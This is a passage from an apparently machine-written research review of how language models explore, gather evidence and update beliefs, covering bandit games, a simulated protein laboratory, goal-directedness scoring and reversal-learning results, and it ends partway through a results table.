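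The model's written reasoning for the same game suggests a simpler explanation for the failure. At low effort, the model noted that C had shown red twice and chose C, ignoring everything after round 2. At high effort, it counted five reds in seven presses for C and three in four for A, and chose A. That was the right answer, since the posterior is 0.44 for A and 0.29 for C. But the model mainly compared the shares of red, which is unreliable. That method would favor a button with one red in one press over a button with nine reds in ten, although the second is about 22 times as likely to be the biased one. A model with a low inference loss usually names the right button, but it may not have computed the posterior.

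### Whether models see what the presses are for

A model could also sample badly because it doesn't realise that its presses should help with the final answer, and so replies with any letter. The prompt gives the rules, the final question and the points, but no advice on choosing what to press. At low effort, GPT-5 made some use of the evidence in its answer but almost none in its presses. After 15 rounds, the button it named as its answer had a posterior of 52% on average, while the button it pressed had one near 25%, no better than chance.

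Some misunderstandings of the task would not lower a model's score. If a model interpreted the aim as seeing as much red as possible, it would still follow the optimal rule, which is to press the available button most likely to show red. But a model would lose points if it interpreted the task as testing every button equally, because it would keep pressing buttons that the evidence had nearly ruled out.

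In the high-effort reasoning above, gpt-oss-20b repeatedly considered whether the biased button might favour green, although the prompt specifies red. A player who took that possibility seriously would have reason to keep pressing a button that showed only green. This example concerns one final answer, so it can't explain the average sampling loss, but it shows that a model can misread the rules even when it reasons at length.

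As with the UCB test, asking a model to name the most likely button before it presses one would help separate errors of inference from errors of choice. Telling the model to press the button it named would then show whether it could follow the optimal rule once it knew the rule.

*Bellman Language Models* (2026) makes a similar separation in a simulated coding job with hidden variables. Anthropic's Claude read a one-page description and estimated the probability of each move's outcomes. A program then used dynamic programming to find the best move in each observed state. The resulting policy took 29.94 minutes per task, the same as a policy based on the true probabilities. When Claude chose the moves itself, the task took 32.96 minutes, or 32.21 if it first reasoned about what each move would reveal.

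Claude evidently understood the job well enough to predict what its moves would do. Prompting it to consider the value of information recovered only a quarter of the loss, so poor planning explains the loss better than a failure to recognise that moves provide information. However, Claude had written the simulated world, including its probabilities, which may have made its estimates unusually accurate. A controller with access to the hidden variables would need only 18.82 minutes, but comparing Claude with it would mostly penalise Claude for lacking information that no move could reveal.

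Late-2026 results from planning tasks look worse for models' ability to seek the information they need. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models 43 tasks, such as scheduling vehicles or staff. The records lacked a few facts that only an operator knew, and the operator answered only questions about specific objects. A plan's loss was 0 if it was optimal and 1 if it was unworkable. The best model's initial plans had an average loss of 0.03 when it received every fact at the start and 0.60 when it had to ask for the missing facts.

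The tasks also include pairs of facts that sound equally important, but only one fact in each pair affects the best plan. In a task with two vehicles, for example, the best routes change if vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 but not if vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. A model whose questions didn't depend on the decision would uncover both kinds of fact equally often. The four models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of their irrelevant counterparts, so they only slightly favored useful questions.

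Tang and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from not asking about what matters. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because a model that has to ask can't fairly be compared with one that receives every fact. Some facts matter only in combination. In the vehicle task, a 25-minute limit on rides changes the best plan only once the other facts are known. Even an ideal questioner might not find all the relevant facts within the operator's 15 messages. Scoring such a questioner would show how much of the rise from 0.03 to 0.60 was avoidable.

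### Tasks in which models gather evidence well

Models sometimes gather evidence well. In *Exploring Exploration with Foundation Agents in Interactive Environments*, Sawyer, Ke and colleagues (2024) had models test objects of various colours and shapes, where an undisclosed feature, such as being blue, earned a reward. A model succeeded if it found a rewarding object within the maximum number of steps an optimal player could need. In the revised version of the experiment, Claude 3.7 and both Gemini 2.5 models matched or nearly matched the optimal player. When the reward required two features, such as a blue cube, most models did much worse, but Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed close to optimal.

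Choosing a useful next object requires ruling out the features that have already failed, so this measure of exploration involves some inference, although Sawyer and colleagues treat it as independent of drawing conclusions. The inference is easy because the results contain no noise, and the purpose of each test is plain because the goal is to find a rewarding object. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest sampling loss of any model in the four-button task as well, so its skill may carry over to noisy evidence.

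A model can also sample well when results are noisy. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, models try to identify an invented protein by choosing from six experiments, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. They are compared with two Bayesian agents. The first updates on the results of the experiments the model chose, like the four-button hybrid, while the second chooses its own experiments and updates on those results. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave the true protein as much probability as the second agent did throughout the simpler version of the task, which it is unlikely to have managed with poorly chosen experiments. Without reasoning, every model fell at least 30 points behind.

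### Giving a program the other half of the job

Harris and Slivkins also test the two abilities separately, but their results seem to show the opposite. Their models were useful for exploration and often poor at exploitation, while Guiomar and colleagues' reasoning models answered well and sampled less well. However, exploration and exploitation in the first study don't cover the same abilities as sampling and answering in the second.

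In the exploitation puzzles, a program supplies the evidence and the model only has to use it, so every model faces the same kind of history. The four-button hybrid reverses these roles, so the model gathers the evidence and a program uses it. In the four-button task, each agent answers from its own presses, which may make the final question easier for some agents than for others.

The simplest puzzle has five arms. The history lists every arm's reward in every round, and the model must name the arm with the highest average. GPT-5 mini was right every time. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse with longer histories and closer averages, which fits the earlier sign that GPT-4 had trouble using a raw list in the bandit game. Since the prompt includes the rule and every arm has the same number of results, this puzzle mainly tests reading and arithmetic.

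Harder puzzles add a context, a set of numbers that each button's expected reward depends on through a formula the model doesn't know. Harris and Slivkins compare the models with linear regression, which estimates the formula from the data. With five buttons, five numbers and 1,000 past rounds, GPT-4o chose the best button about 60% of the time when given the most helpful summary, much less often than regression did. In a smaller puzzle, letting GPT-4 run Python code raised its performance above GPT-5.2's, but the experiment then cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes.

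Regression also clearly beat every model tested, including GPT-5.2, in a puzzle with objects in a room, where the rewards did not follow the linear formula it assumes. It was right 70% of the time. When recommending films, regression earned an average rating of 4.06 out of 5, while GPT-5.2 earned 3.46 from the full history and 3.83 when it saw only the ten most similar past users. The improvement from a shorter history suggests that GPT-5.2 had trouble picking out the relevant records. The four-button task is much less demanding, because a model needs only a few counts to infer the answer.

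In the exploration puzzles, the model suggests a short list of options from a very large set, and UCB then plays 1,000 rounds among them. The model makes its suggestions before seeing any rewards, so the puzzles measure how good its expectations are. Unlike sampling loss, they don't measure how well the model uses earlier results to choose its next test.

Those expectations raised the reward considerably. With ten films chosen from 1,682, the average total reward was 735 for the small model Mistral 7B and 672 for Qwen2.5, compared with 570 for a random selection. With 19 films, the rewards were 675 and 678 respectively, compared with 617 for one random film from each genre. The models had no information about the individual user, so the gain came from general knowledge of films.

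The other exploration results are harder to interpret. GPT-4o wrote titles for research papers from their abstracts, and the reward was the similarity to the real title. With five suggestions in one physics category, it scored 0.68, while a program that retrieved titles from other papers scored 0.40. But the program could not write a title to fit the abstract. On open-ended questions, the models scored about 0.5 to 0.6 and the random baseline scored less than 0.1. That baseline picked random points in the numerical space used to compare answers, which need not correspond to any sensible answer.

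## Dividing a limited budget of measurements

A laboratory scientist has to think of new candidates, rather than choose from a short list, and decide how often to re-test the promising ones. Testing new candidates and re-testing old ones use up the same budget. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) built a simulated protein laboratory called Wellocate to see how language models divide such a budget.

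### A simulated protein laboratory

A candidate in Wellocate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, so there are 160,000 candidates. Each has a true value that the model never sees. A campaign lasts 15 rounds of four measurements, or 60 in total. At the end, the model nominates one candidate, and that candidate's true value is the model's score.

Most variants of a real protein don't work, so the task treats only the top 7% of candidates as viable. The program rejects an order for any other candidate and prompts the model for a replacement. After three rejected replacements in a row, the model loses that measurement. About 15% of orders for viable candidates also fail at random. The rest return the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 7.3% of that value.

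Karim and Keon used three sets of true values, or landscapes. They generated one, the grid, by computer. The other two come from laboratory experiments that set out to measure every variant of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ at four positions. On all three, the best candidate has a value of 8.762, and changing one letter of a viable candidate gives another viable one far more often than a random guess would. A model may remember the published protein results, so Karim and Keon replaced the letters that stand for amino acids with arbitrary ones. With the real letters, Claude Opus 4.7 named the best measured GB1 variant in the first round of 11 of 20 campaigns.

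The other four models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol. All five received the full history before each round and had no tools. They ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and their prompt did not mention that readings contain error.

Three simple programs served as reference policies. The "guessing rule" re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times per round and uses the other measurements to test untried strings that differ from it by one letter. The "model-guided rule" estimates how much each letter adds at each position and tries the strings with the highest predicted values. The "informed rule" works like the guessing rule but has information about which candidates are viable, so it is not a fair reference.

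### Why the highest reading is partly luck

Suppose a player measures 30 candidates once each, and all of them have a true value of 7. The noise has a standard deviation of about 0.51, so the highest of the 30 readings will average about 8.04. That candidate looks much better than the rest only because of noise.

When true values differ, part of a high reading is real. Suppose the true values of the candidates within reach follow a normal distribution with mean 7.2 and standard deviation 0.4, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.55. After one reading y, Bayes' rule gives an expected true value of

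7.2 + [0.4² / (0.4² + 0.55²)] × (y − 7.2) = 7.2 + 0.346 × (y − 7.2).

A reading of 8.4 therefore implies an expected value of only 7.62. About two thirds of the apparent advantage is luck.

Now suppose the runner-up measured 8.3, for an expected value of 7.58, and the player has one measurement left. Re-testing the leader raises the expected value of the final pick by 0.050, because the player would switch if the second reading were low enough. Testing a new candidate raises it by only 0.004, because the player would pick that candidate only if it measured above 8.4. If the true values had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 0.4, the re-test would add 0.105 and the new candidate 0.337. Earlier in a campaign, testing new candidates is worth more than this calculation suggests, because finding a good one also leads the player to better candidates near it.

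The landscapes also differ in how close their best candidates are relative to the noise. On the grid, the ten best candidates lie within 0.32 noise standard deviations of the best, so one reading of each would rank the tenth above the best about 40% of the time. On GB1 they span 2.95 standard deviations, and the same error would occur about 1% of the time. The guessing rule therefore does best with one re-test per round on the grid and none on either protein. Re-testing starts to help on PhoQ when the noise is about four times as large, and on GB1 when it is about eight times as large.

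### Too many re-tests and too few

Karim and Keon split the shortfall of the model's final pick into two parts. Exploration loss is the gap between the best candidate in the landscape and the best one the model measured. Selection loss is the gap between the best measured candidate and the final pick. Exploration loss resembles the sampling loss of the four-button task, but some of it is unavoidable because no player could reliably find the best of 160,000 candidates with 60 measurements.

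| Player | Re-tests, grid | Exploration loss, grid | Selection loss, grid | Total shortfall, grid | Re-tests, GB1 | Total shortfall, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 1.02 | 0.12 | 1.14 | 63% | 3.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 1.04 | 0.02 | 1.06 | 92% | 7.64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 0.94 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 96% | 7.92 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 0.93 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 19% | 2.40 |
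| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 0.70 | 0.38 | 1.07 | 11% | 3.86 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 1% | 2.67 |

Opus, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek chose very well among the candidates they measured, but they measured few because they spent most of the budget re-testing. On GB1, Flash tried an average of 3.9 different candidates per campaign and DeepSeek 2.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little on the grid. It searched about as widely as the guessing rule, but in 78% of campaigns it nominated a candidate it had measured only once, compared with 2% for the rule.

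The grid results overstate the models' weakness, because Karim and Keon chose the guessing rule's number of re-tests after the runs, to suit each landscape, and the models had no such tuning. A guessing rule that never re-tests fell short by 1.05 on the grid, about the same as the five models. The evidence against Flash and DeepSeek is much stronger on GB1, where both fell short by nearly three times as much as the rule. Sol did slightly better than the rule there, but its lead is uncertain because it nominated the same candidate in 12 of its 30 campaigns. On PhoQ the guessing rule fell short by 6.71 and the models by between 6.39 (Sol) and 7.93 (DeepSeek).

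A large share of re-tests would also be easier to defend in a real laboratory, where making a new variant costs more than re-measuring an old one. But some of the models' re-tests were useless because they measured the starting candidate, whose true value is given in the prompt. Excluding those orders lowers Flash's share of re-tests on the grid from 94% to about 70%.

### What a list of new candidates changed

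Karim and Keon tested three explanations for the excessive re-testing by giving the models a different aid for each. A summary of each candidate's readings should help if the models were losing track of their results, a note on how the landscape works should help if they didn't know where to look, and a list of ten untried candidates should help if they were running out of candidates to try. The list, which Karim and Keon call the Menu, contains neighbours of the model's three best candidates, ranked by a simple formula fitted to the model's own readings.

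On the grid, the summary and the note changed the share of re-tests by no more than five percentage points, and sometimes increased it. The Menu lowered that share by 18 points for Opus, 26 for Flash and 31 for DeepSeek. On GB1, the Menu also raised the true value of Flash's and DeepSeek's final picks by more than three units, which closed most of their gap to the guessing rule.

Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test because they run short of candidates worth testing. This fits the GB1 results well, and it means that a high share of re-tests need not reflect caution. Caution about noise is also a poor explanation. When Karim and Keon removed the noise without telling the three models, the models still used between about half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats.

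But difficulty coming up with new candidates can't fully explain the re-testing, because even with the Menu, Flash used about 68% of its measurements on the grid for re-tests and DeepSeek about 60%. The three models could also name usable candidates about as well as the guessing rule, but they rarely tried. The program rejected 72% of the new names they proposed, against 74% for the rule. The measurements lost to rejections don't explain the re-testing either, because the models still used at least three quarters of their measurements for re-tests when rejections didn't count against the budget.

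A separate one-round test suggests that the models repeat measurements out of habit. Every string was valid, and the prompt stated that the readings were exact, so the models could learn nothing from a repeat. Opus still used 24% of its measurements on repeats, Flash 45% and DeepSeek 56%. The tendency to copy frequent choices that Schmied and colleagues found in Gemma may also contribute here.

The Menu might then help partly by interrupting that habit. It shows the model ten new names, which may suggest that it should try some, and ranking them also completes part of the inference for the model. Testing a list of untried neighbours in random order would show how much the ranking matters, and asking the models to name ten untried candidates before ordering would show whether they could have written the list themselves.

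On the grid, models with the Menu chose less well among the candidates they had measured, as expected with fewer readings of each. Flash's best measured candidate improved by 0.17, but its selection loss rose by 0.13. For DeepSeek, the changes were 0.08 and 0.10, so it gained nothing overall. On GB1, the Menu had no detectable effect on the final picks of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sol, which were already trying many candidates.

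Extended reasoning didn't solve the problem either. It lowered re-testing by 7 to 12 points in Opus and Flash, but their final picks on the grid got worse by 0.10 to 0.26. Re-testing less helps only if the new candidates are good, and although both models tried more candidates, the best they found was worse than before.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro's single readings

To see whether more checking would help Gemini 3.1 Pro, Karim and Keon replayed its grid campaigns and replaced the last round with re-tests of its leading candidates. They then made the final pick with a fixed rule based on the average readings, which gave less weight to candidates measured only once. Re-testing the top three in the last round recovered 23% of the model's selection loss, and doing so in the last two rounds recovered 27%. Applying the same rule to the original readings gained almost nothing, so the improvement came from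 the re-tests.

The gain was small because Pro ended its campaigns with dozens of candidates measured only once. Karim and Keon suggest that candidates therefore have to be re-tested throughout the campaign, but one of their own results makes this less certain. A small program that they trained by reinforcement learning on other generated landscapes beat all five models on the grid campaigns. It used only about 10% of its measurements for re-tests, even fewer than Pro, and hardly any of those were on its leading candidates. A player can evidently do well with single readings if it searches well enough, although this program had the advantage of long practice on similar landscapes.

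The prompt may also explain why Pro relies on single readings. It doesn't mention measurement error, so Pro might have misunderstood the task rather than judged the evidence badly. Karim and Keon tested prompts that explain the noise, but only on the three models that already re-tested too much. Opus then re-tested even more. The same explanation might have helped Pro.

### Scoring a model against its own abilities

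Comparing a model with a program shows how much value the model lost, but not whether it could have done better with the abilities it has. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises this problem for comparisons with an optimal policy, since repeated failure may reflect limited ability rather than a lack of pursuit of the goal. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They measured a model's abilities one at a time, predicted how well an agent with those abilities would do if it used them fully, and scored the model against the prediction:

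goal-directedness = (model's result − random result) / (predicted result − random result).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its separate abilities predict, and 0 means it did no better than random choice.

The tasks involve three to five blocks on a table:

- Information Gathering: build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height
- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, divide all the blocks between two towers so that the shorter one is as tall as possible
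- Plan and Execute: do the same by moving the blocks one at a time, while the program sometimes changes a move or inserts irrelevant text
- Combined: measure the blocks, plan the two towers and build them

Measurements have noise of about 10%, but they are free and unlimited, so in principle a model can learn the heights almost exactly.

In the ability tests, the model estimates the height of one block, lists the possible arrangements, calculates a tower's height, picks the best arrangement from a list with heights, and carries out a given plan. A program then uses the results to simulate the Combined task. It adds an error from the height test to each block's height, draws a number of arrangements the model might have thought of, adds calculation errors, chooses the arrangement that looks best, and adds mistakes in execution. The predicted result is the average of 10,000 simulations.

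The difference between the two references is easier to see in a simpler task, where an agent has to choose the taller of two blocks, 9 cm and 8 cm high. Choosing at random gives 8.5 cm on average. With one measurement of each block, the agent chooses wrongly 20% of the time and averages 8.80 cm. With three of each, it would choose wrongly 7.5% of the time and average 8.925 cm. If the agent takes three measurements in the ability test but only one in the task, it gets 59% of the improvement over random choice that the best possible policy offers, a figure that includes the loss due to its limited abilities. It gets 70% of the improvement that its own abilities predict, which excludes that loss.

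Everitt and colleagues tested three Gemini models, three GPT models and two Claude models in March and April 2025. Each model ran each task with 30 random seeds. Most fell short of their predicted results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on Information Gathering and the Combined task was small enough that it might have been due to chance. The test would therefore leave little room to detect improvement in newer models.

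Scores differed between the two references. No model did the Plan and Execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they carried out plans as well in the full task as when tested on that step alone. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at that step alone but no better than the other models at the full task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

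Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one Combined game, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. This looks like a knowing-doing gap, since the model didn't follow the better plan it had come up with itself.

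Fewer measurements are sometimes the right choice, though. In an Information Gathering game with four blocks, the same model measured every block once, then measured the two that looked tallest three more times each, and built the best tower with those ten measurements. A player who only needs to know which blocks are tallest can ignore the exact heights of the short ones, while the height test requires an accurate figure. Taking fewer measurements is evidence of a fault only because most models also built worse towers than predicted.

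Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that its answer didn't matter. In Information Gathering, encouragement improved the model's results and discouragement worsened them, especially with five blocks, but the encouraged model still fell far short of its predicted result. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that discouraging prompts reliably lowered effort and performance across several models, while encouraging prompts had mixed effects and changed effort more than results.

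### Whether abilities measured alone carry over

The prediction assumes that a model can use each ability as well inside the larger task as it can on its own. This might not hold because the larger task makes the conversation longer, and models often do worse with long prompts. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they were given the whole task at once, so the length of the text doesn't explain most of the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in the Combined task with four or more blocks.

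However, this check also tells the model what to do next, so it removes the need to plan as well as discouraging rushing. Everitt and colleagues found in the transcripts that the models nearly always had the right approach, which makes poor planning a less likely explanation. But three of the four tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement a model thinks of may not be the best.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why even perfect accuracy on separate skills cannot rule out failure on a task that combines them. The larger task can create situations that the separate tests never included. In the Combined task, for example, a model has to use its own uncertain height estimates to choose an arrangement. The planning tests supply exact heights, so they don't show whether a model can recognise that its estimates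 are still too rough to plan with.

A model that handles tasks well separately can do worse when they are combined, even if the tasks are unrelated. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected difficult science questions that a model had answered correctly in all three separate attempts, then put several into one prompt. With ten questions per prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, and several smaller open models lost more.

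The questions were independent, so the models had no combined plan to work out, but they still reasoned less about each one. In the median case across the open models and sets of questions, reasoning per question shrank roughly as k^(−0.54) for k questions, which leaves about 29% of the original amount when k is 10. Questions that had needed long reasoning on their own were worst affected. This supports Everitt and colleagues' view that models put less effort into each part of a larger job. But the models cut their reasoning by about the same proportion on every question, which looks more like an automatic response to length than a lack of interest in the goal.

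A model might also stop early because of goals it learned in training. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. Taking more measurements would conflict with that training even when the task doesn't penalize them, so stopping after a few could be a reasonable compromise between the goal in the prompt and the goals from training. The score would still show that the model didn't fully pursue the stated goal, but it wouldn't show that the model made a mistake.

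Low effort in the ability test has the opposite effect and makes the prediction too easy to meet. In one height test, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three measurements, averaged them and stopped, although there was no limit on the number it could take. Its error of 0.20 cm was lucky, since an estimate from three readings of a block that size would typically be off by about half a centimetre. The test recorded what the model did with three readings, but the model could clearly have averaged more.

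Suppose two agents each take three measurements per block when choosing between the 9 cm and 8 cm blocks. The first also takes three in the ability test, so its predicted result equals its actual result and it scores 1. The second takes 30 in the ability test, which makes its predicted result almost exactly 9 cm, and it scores 0.85. The two agents choose equally well, but the one that took more measurements in the ability test gets the lower score.

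Low effort in the height test did not reverse the ranking of models by goal-directedness. Except for Gemini 1.5 Flash, models that took more measurements in the test also tended to have higher goal-directedness scores. They would have tended to have lower scores if low effort were the main source of high scores. Low effort could still have raised every score. Everitt and colleagues could reduce this problem by fixing the amount of evidence, for example by giving each model ten readings and asking for the height. The test would then measure how well the model uses readings, and the number it chooses to take in the larger task would count separately.

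## Updating beliefs when feedback arrives and rewards change

In most bandit experiments, each arm's reward distribution stays fixed, so an early result is as informative as a late one. When rewards change during a game, old results become misleading, and the player has to decide how quickly to discount them and how often to recheck options it has already rejected.

### Random and directed exploration

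*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) uses two bandit tasks from psychology. In one, the average rewards stay fixed for ten rounds. In the other, every arm's average reward drifts from round to round, whether or not the player chooses it.

The experimenters distinguish random from directed exploration. A player explores randomly when its choices are noisy and it sometimes takes an arm that looks worse, regardless of how much it knows about that arm. Directed exploration favours arms whose value is uncertain, as UCB does by adding a bonus for uncertainty. Both produce choices a greedy player would not make, so the experimenters need a model of how the player chooses to tell them apart.

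The learning part of that model is a Kalman filter, which keeps an estimate of each arm's average reward and a variance v that measures how uncertain the estimate is. When the player pulls an arm,

new estimate = old estimate + K × (reward − old estimate), with K = v / (v + noise variance).

The pull also shrinks v. Drift then adds a little to the variance of every arm, so an arm that the player neglects becomes uncertain again. In a common version of the choice part, each arm gets the score

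estimate + φ × uncertainty,

where the uncertainty is the square root of v, and another parameter sets how reliably the player picks the arm with the highest score. Low reliability means random exploration, and a positive φ means directed exploration.

Suppose the favourite arm has an estimate of 60 and an uncertainty of 4, while a neglected arm has an estimate of 55 and an uncertainty of 12. With φ = 1, the scores are 64 and 67, so the player leans towards the neglected arm. With φ = −0.5, the scores are 58 and 49, so the player avoids the neglected arm even more than a greedy player would.

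In the fixed bandit, both prompted reasoning and built-in thinking modes moved the models towards the human mix of random and directed exploration. But reasoning did not reliably improve their play, because it raised regret in three of five comparisons. With only ten rounds, the models had little time to benefit from exploring.

In the drifting bandit, people and the best models had a similar regret of about 1,500, but they explored differently. The estimate for directed exploration was 0.879 for people and negative for every model. Regret can still be equal because both checking and not checking can lose points. Over 200 rounds, a player who uses every tenth round to test an arm that yields 10 points less than its favourite loses 200 points. A player who fails to notice for 20 rounds that the arm has become 10 points better than the favourite loses the same amount.

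A negative estimate could arise without any aversion to uncertainty, because the models' prompt never mentioned that the average rewards drift. A player who thinks the rewards are fixed has little reason to return to an arm that did badly over many pulls, and does not become less sure about it with time. The Kalman filter assumes drift, so it treats the unchosen arm as increasingly uncertain, which can make the player appear to be avoiding uncertainty. A habit of repeating the last choice could have the same effect, unless the choice model includes a separate term for it. Running the same game with a prompt that mentions the drift would show how much of the difference from people is due to a wrong assumption about the task.

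### Stated beliefs without choices

An experimenter can ask a model for its beliefs instead of inferring them from its choices. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models receive evidence over many turns but never choose what to observe.

In the simplest task, a model sees 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias and predicts the next flip after each one. A program reads the probabilities that the model gives to the two answer letters, then swaps the letters and averages the results to cancel any preference for one of them. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian probability of heads is

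(1 + heads) / (2 + flips),

or 0.73 after 15 heads in 20 flips. The score is the average distance from this reference.

The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but not by the right amount. Smaller models' predictions stayed too close to 0.5, while those of larger models often went too far towards 0 or 1. The message that asks for the prediction includes the running totals of heads and tails, so miscounting is an unlikely cause. Even so, the error depended on how the flips were grouped. Qwen's 3B model was off by an average of 26 percentage points when each message contained one flip, 15 when each contained ten, and 18 when all 100 came in one message.

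In a second task, the model sees 50 film ratings from one user, infers which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues replaced the film titles with numbered labels. They scored both answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones. The score ranges from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for no overlap.

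| Model | Distance, user type | Distance, rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models were best at identifying the user's type, but in both model families, larger models made rating predictions that were further from the reference. Samanta and colleagues conclude that models can infer something hidden about a user without reliably using it. Reminding a model which user type it had found most likely helped some models modestly.

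Overconfidence could explain much of the pattern. If the reference probabilities for one to five stars are 5%, 10%, 25%, 35% and 25%, a model that spreads its probability evenly has a distance of 25. A model that puts all its probability on four stars, the most likely rating, has a distance of 65. The small models may therefore score well more because they spread their probability widely than because they predict well.

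The comparison with the Bayesian reasoner is also unfair, because the reasoner is given every user type's rating of the film to be predicted. The prompt gives the model each type's average rating for the 50 films, but not for that one. The model has to guess that rating from films with similar features, so some of its error was unavoidable even if it identified the user perfectly.

The remaining two tasks have no exact Bayesian answer. In one, a simulated patient describes symptoms over several turns and the model judges how urgent the case is. Even when patients reported accurately, the models wrongly classed 54% to 95% of urgent cases as emergencies. In the other, the model judges who was at fault in a personal dispute. Models were more lenient towards the person telling the story when they talked with that person than when they read the same facts without a conversation.

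As in Harris and Slivkins' exploitation puzzles, the models in these tasks don't gather the evidence themselves, so poor exploration cannot cause their errors. But the size of an error in belief is a poor guide to its effect on a decision. Suppose the correct estimates for two arms are 0.65 and 0.45. A model that estimates 0.90 and 0.20 is off by 0.25 on each but still ranks the better arm first, while a model that estimates 0.54 and 0.56 is off by only 0.11 on each but ranks the worse arm first.

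The coin task records the model's expected chance of heads but not how sure the model is of it, which is essential for exploration. A learner that has seen no flips and one that has seen 50 heads and 50 tails should both answer 0.5, but another flip is far more informative for the first. The task also cannot detect a knowing-doing gap, where a model identifies the right choice but doesn't act on it.

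The belief a model states is also not always the one that drives its choice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares models' stated beliefs in repeated games with beliefs estimated from their internal activity. In early rounds, the internal updates were much closer to Bayes' rule than the stated ones. Both got worse as the games went on, and Llama 3.1 70B's internal updates started at about the right size but became too small.

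### Learning rates for good and bad surprises

Psychologists often describe learning with a simpler rule than Bayes':

new value = old value + rate × (reward − old value).

The difference in brackets is the surprise. If the old value is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the rate is 0.2, the new value is 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. The higher the rate, the more closely the learner follows recent results. Some versions use separate rates for good and bad surprises.

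Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, fitted this version to the choices of Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. Claude visited four casinos 24 times each. Every casino had two slot machines, each with a 25% or 75% chance of paying $0.50 and otherwise paying nothing. The fitted learning rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. People show the same asymmetry, but less strongly.

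With those rates, a machine that starts at $0.25 and pays out once rises to $0.47. It then takes six losses in a row to bring the value back below $0.25. The asymmetry also distorts the long-run average. If wins count as 1 and losses as 0, the value of a machine with win probability p settles around

0.87p / [0.87p + 0.10(1 − p)],

which is 0.74 for the machine that wins only 25% of the time. That is well above the 0.5 at which an untried machine starts, so such a learner could stay with the bad machine and never try the better one. This would be a suffix failure caused by biased learning, even though the learner always chose the arm it valued most.

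Schubert and colleagues then also told Claude what the machine it had not chosen would have paid. Claude learned more from that machine's bad results than from its good ones, but the asymmetry disappeared when someone else had made the choice. Claude seemed to give extra weight to results that confirmed its own decisions.

A simple tendency to repeat the last choice could also explain all three results. A player with this tendency will appear to learn a lot from its own wins, little from its own losses, and a lot from bad outcomes for the option it did not choose. The tendency would not extend to choices that someone else made. The learning model has no term for repetition, so its fitted learning rates may reflect this tendency. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that another process could have produced the pattern.

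The asymmetry may also be useful. Schubert and colleagues trained small networks to maximise reward on tasks of this kind, and the networks showed the same asymmetries while outperforming both Claude and people. Unequal learning rates are therefore not enough to show that a learner is making an error. However, the networks were trained on machines with fixed chances of winning, and giving losses little weight is riskier when a loss could mean that the machine has changed.

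### When the better option reverses

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested that case with three recent models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. In each of 250 rounds, the model chooses planet E or planet V and gains or loses 100 coins. The chances of a gain on E and V are 80% and 20%, 50% and 50%, or 20% and 80%. The prompt says that the better planet may change several times, but not when. The model must answer with a single letter.

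The program changes the reward probabilities once seven of the last ten choices are correct, or after 16 rounds if that hasn't happened. The fixed schedule cycles through the three settings in order, while on the random schedule the next setting is equally likely to be either of the other two. Each model played 200 games per schedule, and Wang and colleagues compared the results with earlier human data.

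| Player and schedule | Switches after a loss | Rounds spent on the old favourite | Regret after a change | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, fixed | 4% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, random | 4% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, fixed | 24% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, random | 21% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
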